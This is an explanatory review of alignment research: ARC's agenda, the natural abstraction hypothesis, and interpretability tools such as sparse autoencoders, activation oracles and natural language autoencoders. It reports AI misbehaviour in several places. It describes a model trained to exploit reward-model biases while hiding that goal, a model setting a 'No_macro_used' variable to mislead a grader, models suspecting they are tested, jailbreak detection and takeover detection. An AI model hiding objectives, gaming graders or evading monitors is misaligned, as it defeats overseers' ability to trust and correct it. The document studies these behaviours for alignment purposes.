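Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he said that he would spend the next six months mainly on its research agenda, that Jacob Hilton would stay as vice president of research, and that ARC would probably grow quickly. It was hiring a chief of staff and someone to automate as much of its research as possible with language models. In September he joined the OpenAI board, where he serves on the safety committee.

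Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the agenda is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. It may not have much longer than that, since his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he sees a one in three chance, if nothing slows AI down, of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year.

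Little of the current work is about eliciting latent knowledge directly. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes an organisation that now works on matching sampling. The visitor who wrote it had found ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments. Winer puts mechanistic anomaly detection last in his list of what the plan needs, and marks it optional. He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". Some of his colleagues are more optimistic.

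Yet the plan still needs mechanistic anomaly detection, or something that does the same job, because estimating how often the catastrophe detector returns 1 is no help if the AI can fool the detector. ARC intends to also train against a second signal, provided by mechanistic anomaly detection, which would be 1 whenever the detector returns 0 for an unusual reason.

The same gap came up when a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked how an explanation would reveal that a model had started to pursue some other goal. Christiano answered that people could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and that this probability would jump when the model began an attempt to take over. The word "trying", he said, would never appear in the system's output. He thought good answers to questions like this would get people most of what they want. But if nobody would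 notice a takeover even after investigating, he said, researchers would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe rather than to the observations.

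## 2020 to 2026: the bet that different learners form the same concepts

It would be much easier to refer to the causes of what people observe if every capable learner settled on roughly the same ones. The vault's owners could then expect to find something like the concept "diamond" inside the predictor. John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem in 2020, calls this possibility the natural abstraction hypothesis.

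An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a system and keeps what helps to predict other things. A gear contains many atoms, but the angle it has turned through is all you need to know about it to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it can ignore the movement of each hair, because effects that small get lost in noise before they reach the mouse. An animal with different goals would need to know much the same things about the cat.

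### Three claims in one hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims, each of which would help with ontology identification in a different way.

| Claim | What it means | How it would help to find "diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, whatever matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system | There would be few candidates to search through |
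| Convergence | A wide variety of learners use roughly the same summaries | The AI's model would contain the candidates, and would still contain them after its physics improved |
| Human compatibility | People's everyday concepts are among these summaries | One of the candidates would be what people mean by "diamond" |

AIs could form the same concepts as one another but different concepts from people. A translation from one AI's concepts into human ones might then work for the next AI, but somebody would still have to find it.

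Wentworth's main argument for abstractability is based on chaos. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, until the starting positions no longer help to predict anything. Only the quantities that can't change remain useful for prediction, namely the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. These quantities appear in the ideal gas law.

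If all three claims are true, they would also weaken the ELK report's argument against penalising complex reporters. That argument depends on the dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones getting longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor already has a compact summary for each human concept, the dictionary could stay short however large the predictor gets.

Wentworth also offers an answer to Arbital's question of how a goal should survive a change in physics. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he argues that people can refer to a summary without knowing everything in it, so they can keep learning about the thing they were already referring to. For example, when people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they didn't decide that trees had never existed and that forests were full of "cell-trees".

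Other commenters doubted that even people share their concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for a refuge in case of trouble, and the navigators found bird's-eye maps just as hard to understand. Another commenter thought "tree" was much more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and the accidents of evolution.

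Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect every mind to use every abstraction. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are spaced apart, so two people who both have a concept can't have versions of it that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, a gear's temperature and its speed would each be natural abstractions, but the temperature plus 0.37 times the speed would not. He thinks this spacing is why people can learn a word from a handful of examples.

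If different learners form the same concepts, a few examples could be enough to pick out "diamond", which would matter a great deal for specifying goals. But some concepts seem to have boundaries that people can adjust. For example, nothing about land determined how high ownership should extend. American law used to give landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height, and changed when aeroplanes arrived.

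### Natural latents

To test the hypothesis, researchers need a definition of "natural abstraction" that doesn't mention people. The current version is the natural latent, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define by two conditions. Take two things that an agent can observe, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two separate parts of a gas. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it satisfies both of these:

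- **Mediation.** Once the agent knows $\Lambda$, seeing $X_1$ gives no further help in predicting $X_2$, or the other way round.
- **Redundancy.** The agent could work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\approx 0,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\approx 0.$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

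Temperature satisfies both conditions for a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in either part, and once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything about the positions of the molecules in one part from those in the other. Satisfying only one condition is easy. The number 7 is trivially redundant, since anyone can produce it without looking at the gas, but it doesn't explain why the two parts are equally warm. A complete record of every molecule mediates, but nobody could reconstruct it from half the gas.

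The conditions usually hold only approximately, as a coin of unknown bias shows. If 1,000 flips are split into two halves of 500, the halves are related, because 310 heads in the first half suggests about 310 in the second. But for someone who already knows the bias, the first half adds no information about the second, so the bias mediates exactly.

It is also nearly redundant. From 500 flips, one can estimate the bias to within about

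$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{500}}\approx 0.02.$$

If the halves have 310 and 298 heads, the estimates are 0.62 and about 0.60. But no number of flips reveals every decimal place, so the exact bias doesn't satisfy the redundancy condition. The bias rounded to one decimal place comes closer to satisfying it, as both estimates here round to 0.6. Seeing one half reduces the uncertainty about the rounded bias from about 3.4 bits to roughly half a bit, on average. However, mediation is no longer exact, because the first half still provides some information about where between 0.55 and 0.65 the true bias lies.

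Dividing the flips into two large groups matters because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant over 1,000 separate flips. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* groups 1,000 die rolls in the same way.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either observation alone and accounts for everything the two have in common. For instance, the heights of two brothers are correlated because of shared genes and upbringing, but nobody can work out the genes and upbringing from one brother's height.

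### When one agent's concept must exist in another's model

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models have different latent variables. It assumes three things:

1. They give the same probabilities to everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ might turn out to be.
2. They divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way.
3. Each agent's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

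Alice and Bob can disagree about anything else in the world. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if hers is natural. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of hers.

The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it as $f_1(X_1)$ or as $f_2(X_2)$ and always get the same answer. Since Bob's latent mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given any value of it, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But two independent quantities can only be equal every time if neither varies. So each value of Bob's latent leaves just one possible value for Alice's.

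The converse relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could use $X_1$ itself, since anyone who knows $X_1$ has nothing more to learn about it from $X_2$. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if it could be computed from $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so to guarantee that her latent is a function of his, it has to be redundant, meaning that it can be computed from either variable alone.

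If both agents have natural latents, each can work out the other's. The theorem also tolerates errors. If Bob's latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and Alice's misses redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le \epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 coin flips. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that, nearly all of it from cases where the coin is close to fair. Any variable that fully explains the connection between the batches must therefore determine Alice's answer to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors more carefully halves that figure.

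In the SmartVault, $X_1$ could be the morning's footage and $X_2$ the afternoon's. Suppose the diamond has a scratch that shows up clearly in both. Then any predictor that fully accounts for the link between morning and afternoon must contain the information about the scratch, even if it has nothing else in common with a human mind. It can also contain information that people lack, because the guarantee is only that Bob's model contains the information in Alice's concept. This makes the guarantee better suited to very capable systems than a claim that their concepts will match ours.

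However, the theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which is a serious limitation. The vault's owners and the predictor may agree about ordinary footage, but they disagree about a plan that exploits a flaw only the predictor knows about, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. The theorem also covers only agents that have already learned their models, so it doesn't show that training will lead a network to represent natural latents separately from everything else.

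### Results from 2026

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser definition, the stochastic natural latent. Suppose a bathroom's temperature determines whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Once a person has seen the mirror, they learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking their skin for goose pimples, but they still don't know the temperature. The stricter definition would require them to know it. In this example, a strict latent could be whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror, as long as goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

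*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is an attempt to prove that whenever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one also exists, with errors of a similar size. A proof published in 2025, after four months of work, contained a wrong step, and attempts to repair it failed. A new proof was published in August 2026.

The proof brings the theory a little closer to real data. Researchers can search a dataset for a loose natural latent by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. This kind is easier to look for, and the proof connects it to the strict kind, to which the translation guarantee applies.

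*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies convergence by comparing the structure of whole models. A transducer is a machine with internal states that takes inputs and produces outputs, much like de Blanc's finite state models. One agent might model the five-cell corridor with five states, while another uses ten because it also records whether it has made an odd or even number of moves. Both make the same predictions, and merging the second agent's states in pairs gives the first agent's model. The hope is that all models of the same behaviour reduce to one minimal model in this way. The paper aims to extend an earlier result of this type to models that are noisy and only approximately right, as any trained network would be.

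### The 2023 critique

When Chan and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023, its best-known result was Wentworth's telephone theorem. The theorem is about information that passes through a long chain of stages, as in the children's game of telephone. In the limit, only information that passes perfectly from each stage to the next survives.

They objected that useful concepts aren't found in the infinite limit. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Soares complained in *A rough and incomplete review* (2023) that the theorem covers only the infinite case and that Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth agreed that finite cases were important and later said they were harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely answers the objection about finite cases, because it applies to any two observations and bounds the error.

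Their other objections are harder to answer. One is that the definitions depend on how one divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share the information of which side they are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in this example those two quantities share no information. Wentworth replied that physics suggests a preferred division, because nearby things affect one another directly and distant things don't. Jenner answered that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable even for a large number of particles. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the agents already agree on the division.

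They also objected that an AI's activations could contain information that people can't read. Cryptographers use functions that anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse. If an AI scrambled the diamond's position with such a function, the position would still be a function of its activations, and the theorem would hold, but people couldn't recover the position. Wentworth accepted this and said the problem had become his main focus.

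The problem also arises with orbits. The shape of an orbit can be recovered from any stretch of it, so a network that fully accounts for how one stretch relates to the next must contain that shape. Liu and colleagues used probes to find the shape in both of their orbit networks, but the probes recovered it more accurately from the network that fitted ellipses than from the one that computed forces.

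Chan and colleagues also pointed out that no theorem showed that varied learners converge, that natural abstractions are spaced apart, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth, who had once described abstractability as basically proven, conceded that he had been overexcited. Chan and colleagues were worried by the lack of major experiments in almost two years, although Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical. He said he had run small experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than produce work that was easy to defend.

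Much of this criticism still applies. The 2025 theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist, but the claim that different learners will form human-like concepts depends on evidence from actual learners. Wentworth makes a related distinction in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, where he treats abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured and holds that whether a learner's internal organisation reflects that structure must be shown separately.

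### Is "diamond" a natural latent?

In *What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK* (2022), Wentworth looks for the diamond in the vault's video. The diamond's shape and the way it reflects light are natural abstractions because one can work them out from many different frames. Its position at each moment is also a natural abstraction, since a few visible patches of the stone are enough to predict where the others will be. The rules of its motion are natural abstractions too, since one can estimate them from any three frames in a row.

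Now a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the picture lacks, the later frames no longer carry information about the earlier ones, and the predictor's forecasts would treat the diamond and the picture as different objects. This way of detecting a fake is attractive because it uses no human labels. But a picture that reproduced the diamond perfectly, flaw included, would pass, because the test only compares parts of the footage with each other, and the footage would be the same as if the diamond had stayed.

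For the perfect copy, Wentworth suggests using the predictor's knowledge of how objects move. An efficient predictor might never calculate what happens behind the screen, since it only has to forecast what the screen shows. But if people can access its rules of motion, they could in principle apply them to the hidden diamond themselves.

A diamond maximiser needs the general concept of diamond, not the concept of one particular stone. The crystal structure is arguably natural, since any small piece of a diamond reveals the repeating pattern of its atoms. But any large enough piece would also reveal what share of the diamond's atoms are carbon-14, so that share is redundant too. A natural latent could therefore include everything relevant about an unusual diamond and still leave people to decide whether it counts as diamond.

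"Person" is an even harder case. Most cells in a body share the same genome, so a lot of information about a person is redundant in the required sense. But a genome isn't what people care about when they care about someone. Nobody has shown that a mind or its wellbeing satisfies the two conditions, so human compatibility is still a conjecture for concepts like these.

Finding a natural latent in a real network is a further problem, for which Wentworth proposes resampling. Applied to a video, the method erases one frame, has the predictor fill it in from all the others, and repeats this with other frames for a very long time. Only redundant information, which the remaining frames can restore, survives. A fly that appears in only two frames will soon vanish, because the predictor will at some point fill in one of those frames without it, and then the other. The diamond's scratch survives because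 hundreds of other frames always show it.

This would take a huge amount of computation on real video and would produce one summary that mixes together the diamond, the wall and the lighting. Wentworth hoped to separate them by resampling some pixels more often than others. If information about the diamond fades faster when the pixels showing it are resampled more often, that information must be stored mostly in those pixels. As of 2022, he hadn't worked out the mathematics. Resampling also uses only the predictor's forecasts, so someone would still have to find which activations represent the diamond.

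### How similar are trained networks?

Machine-learning researchers have meanwhile compared networks directly. In the best-known paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that networks are converging on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked which other items each model placed closest to a given one. Two models with all the same neighbours would score 1. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that roughly five in six neighbours were different.

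Researchers have suggested several reasons why networks might converge:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the choice.
- Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that others have also found.
- Gradient descent tends to favour simple solutions, which may be the same for different networks.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several easily confused claims about embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent texts or pictures. Different networks' embeddings may have a common structure, that structure may be growing, it may describe the world accurately, and it may even capture the fundamental structure of reality. Evidence for the earlier claims isn't enough to establish the later ones.

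The paper also notes that Huh and colleagues' formal argument assumes a one-to-one match between what happens in the world and what a network observes. This assumption fails in the cases ELK is meant to handle. If a perfect screen hides a theft, the network observes the same thing as it would if no theft had happened.

Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, came closer to ontology identification by learning to translate the embeddings of one text model into those of another without any examples of the same text in both. This can work only if the two sets of embeddings have shapes so similar that rotating and stretching one set makes it fit over the other. In the best cases, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the real ones (1 means they point in the same direction), and the method correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled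 texts.

De Blanc wanted a map like this in 2011, one that depends only on the structure of the two models. It is encouraging that gradient descent can find one between real networks trained separately. But both networks learned from human text, and the result concerns embeddings of whole texts, which is far from finding a predictor's representation of whether a diamond has moved.

Other evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work showing that different image networks often develop similar internal circuits, and that language models of many sizes develop parts that continue repeated patterns. But in a 2023 study, small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the same data in the same sequence. Separate training runs of the language model BERT have also generalised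 differently on new tasks. Liu and colleagues' two orbit networks also differed from each other.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* concludes that some convergence can sometimes be found among models trained for similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear. That seems a fair description of the evidence, which makes it worth looking for human concepts in a network but is too weak for anyone to rely on finding a particular one.

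### Learners that have outgrown human data

Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from text people wrote or pictures people took and captioned. One of Wentworth's commenters pointed out in 2021 that a system trained to predict captions has to learn the concepts in the captions. So if a hundred language models all represent depression as a single condition, that might be because it is a single condition, or only because people write about it as one. A higher similarity score wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

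Learners that don't depend on human descriptions are better evidence for convergence. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers have found human chess concepts inside it. Both examples are limited, though, because lines are about the simplest things a visual system can detect, and chess is a small world with rules that people invented. Finding familiar concepts in AlphaZero also doesn't show how much of its play depends on unfamiliar ones.

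Even if today's networks agreed perfectly, we still wouldn't know what happens when a system understands something better than people do. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, though it seemed entirely natural once people had it. The commenter suggested that humanity may likewise lack concepts that an AI will find first. Chan and colleagues describe a more hopeful possibility, in which any general-purpose learner can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. People could then learn the AI's new concepts as they learned zero, except for those too complex for a human brain.

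Wentworth has a partial answer for those as well. Nobody can hold the full range of tree DNA sequences in their head, but people can still refer to that range, discuss it and predict things from it. A person might likewise refer to a summary in an AI's model without grasping all of it, though they would still need a way to check that it was the right one.

For the vault, it would be enough if the AI kept the concept "diamond" as it learned more, even if people didn't share all of its concepts. The similarity scores don't test this, because they come from networks that know roughly what people know, processing pictures and texts that people understand. Wentworth's 2021 plan included a more direct test, which was to train learners in simulated worlds where the researchers already know the right abstractions and see which abstractions the learners form. Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments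 were a small test of this kind.

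## 2022 to 2026: the bet on reading concepts out of networks

Even if a network has a compact concept of "diamond", someone still has to find it among the activations. Interpretability researchers try to do this by examining how a network computes its outputs. The ELK report asked how complicated their interpretations would have to become and how anyone would decide which ones were correct.

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that even a single unit, or neuron, that seems to track the diamond might instead track whether a human thinks there is a diamond. Researchers might rule this out by checking how the neuron connects to others. More complicated interpretations have far more alternatives, so researchers need rules for choosing among them. If they could write those rules down completely, they could also use them as a loss function to train a reporter, which would be a plausible solution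 to ELK. Otherwise, they have to hope that methods that work on today's networks will keep working.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron rarely stands for a single concept. A language model seems to store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, as the taxi network did. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. A sparse autoencoder can have a very long code, but training penalizes it for using many entries at once.

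Let $h$ be the list of activations. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat h$. In a standard version, gradient descent adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

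The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second keeps the strengths low, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

Suppose there are only two activations, with values 3 and 4, and three directions: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 0.1$, three possible codes compare like this:

| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
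| 3 × A and 4 × B | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × C | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 × C | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 4 | 1.4 |

The second code is better because it describes the activations accurately with a single direction. Training over a large body of text finds a dictionary of directions that can describe most activations with a few entries each.

Researchers call each of these directions a feature, and they often use the same word for the concept they think the direction represents. Finding that concept is a separate step, because nothing in the loss rewards directions that people can understand. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for what they have in common. Researchers then check how well the label predicts the feature's strength on other text. As Šekrst and Geld point out, this check can't distinguish the right label from one that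 is only correlated with it. If a feature is strong whenever the vault's camera shows the diamond, the right label could be "diamond", "picture of a diamond" or "people will think the diamond is safe".

In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied the method to a language model with a single layer and found thousands of features, many of them easy to recognise, such as one for Arabic script. In 2024 they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. These results suggest that some human concepts can each be matched to a single direction in a model's activations.

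Measuring how many of the network's concepts such a dictionary captures is harder, because nobody has a correct list to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by using artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the four leading designs it tests recover only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions account for about 71% of the variation in the data. So a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary has the right entries.

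### Losing to a simple probe

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful. Their task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Some contained jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The final test used new jailbreaks and also harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

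The researchers thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage here, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But an ordinary linear probe on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, while a probe on a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder on more conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

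The features did help the DeepMind team notice that its harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, which a probe could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods were about as good at spotting such problems. Their companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how promising early results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

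Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That idea could be false even if an autoencoder broke the activations down perfectly. Another reader suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that had a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the dataset defined it. A feature for schmarmful intent would describe the model correctly but detect harmful intent slightly inaccurately. This mismatch is a small-scale version of the ontology identification problem, and it may explain part of the gap. It doesn't explain why the reconstructions had lost information that a linear probe could use.

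Marks also thought that most of the value of interpretability lay in cases where no available data separates two mechanisms. In one of his examples, a model's answers might reflect either its own estimate of what is correct or what people think is correct, as with the direct translator and the human simulator. A linear probe helps little in such cases because it needs labels that distinguish the two. In earlier work, Marks and others took a classifier that predicted people's professions from biographies, relying partly on gender, and removed its gender features by hand. They did this without any data that separated gender from profession. He accepted that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than it seemed.

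Gender features are easy to recognise from examples. The vault's owners, however, would have to distinguish a feature for "the diamond is safe" from one for "viewers will think the diamond is safe", and in every example they can check, the two features would be either both strong or both weak.

### An audit of a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic researchers set up a test in which they knew what was wrong with a model and the investigators didn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reused the model, describes how it was made. The researchers started from Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores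 to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. They left out the other five to see whether the model had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, and it exploited those as well.

Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

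Some of the successful investigators used sparse autoencoders, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a follow-up in which an AI agent did the auditing. The agent succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data didn't include the fictitious study. They suggest the autoencoder may mostly have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. The vault's owners couldn't rely on such a search, because nobody has written a document about the transistor flaw.

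### Asking about activations in English

Someone with a sparse autoencoder still has to search through a great many labels. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question with a few placeholder symbols in front of it, and add the recorded activations to the copy's own activations at those positions. They then fine-tune the copy on about a million examples of three kinds:

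- questions about the instructions a chatbot was given, such as what tone it should take;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- requests to predict up to 20 of the tokens (words or word fragments) that came before or after the activations.

The oracle can then answer questions unlike those it trained on. With the models trained to give hints about a secret word, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained a person's name but none of their tastes. It correctly named tastes such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

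An activation oracle closely resembles the reporter in the ELK report, since both learn from questions whose answers people already know. It also has a version of the reporter's fault, called text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, much as the human simulator answers from the predicted video. This makes oracles hard to evaluate. The test with the invented people rules out text inversion for the oracle's correct answers, but most of its answers were wrong.

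Karvonen and colleagues add that the oracle answers even when it has little information, because it never learned to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their own oracle about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by about 10%.

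### Training on the round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted descriptions that required neither a question nor a known answer. Their natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a few paragraphs of English. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error of the round trip,

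$$\mathcal L = E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{reconstruct}(z)\rVert^2 .$$

At each step, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the descriptions that led to the closest reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from its errors through ordinary supervised learning. The usual score is the share of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's versions scored 0.6 to 0.8.

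This loss doesn't require the description to be in readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at a certain point in a document, and first trained both parts on the text it wrote. A further penalty kept the verbaliser close to that style.

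The descriptions have helped with real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's output never mentioned.

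The researchers also repeated the audit of the hidden objective with an AI agent. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text didn't help. This result is more convincing than the original audit, though the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from the fictitious study. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version that read a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model.

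The descriptions also contain many false statements. One described a passage on Korean history as citing a particular royal chronicle, when the passage was only about similar records. Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more often true than those that don't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings with another method. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, while an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

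One such claim is that a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often during tests than in ordinary use, and usually less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that any internal state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, even if it is not a belief about being tested. The evidence fits several concepts that normally occur together, as it does with the labels of sparse autoencoders.

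### Does an accurate reconstruction make an explanation true?

A description that sounds right but is wrong should produce a poor reconstruction, and to some extent it does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. The effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

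Šekrst and Geld argue that the round trip tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, which is different from describing the activation correctly. For example, the nickname "Tiny" can pick out one man in an office even if he is the tallest person there.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference on one publicly released model. It used the reconstructor in place of a human reader to test which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The correct description matched better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which could easily be chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test was also generous, because the reconstructor's output could be compared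 with the real activation, and no human reader can make that comparison.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, by Dingeto (2026), reports a similar pattern. Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the reversals noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the method isn't very sensitive. But the reconstructions also still worked after paraphrasing and failed when he hid the content words, so they seem to depend on the gist. Most of the missing details weren't in the activation, and the verbaliser had apparently filled them in to suit the theme.

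Dingeto found a stranger failure in small artificial worlds where he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, so that a false statement carried information only that reconstructor could use. The larger released models show little sign of this. Translating Anthropic's descriptions into French barely affected the reconstructions, and Denamganaï found that rewording also had very little effect.

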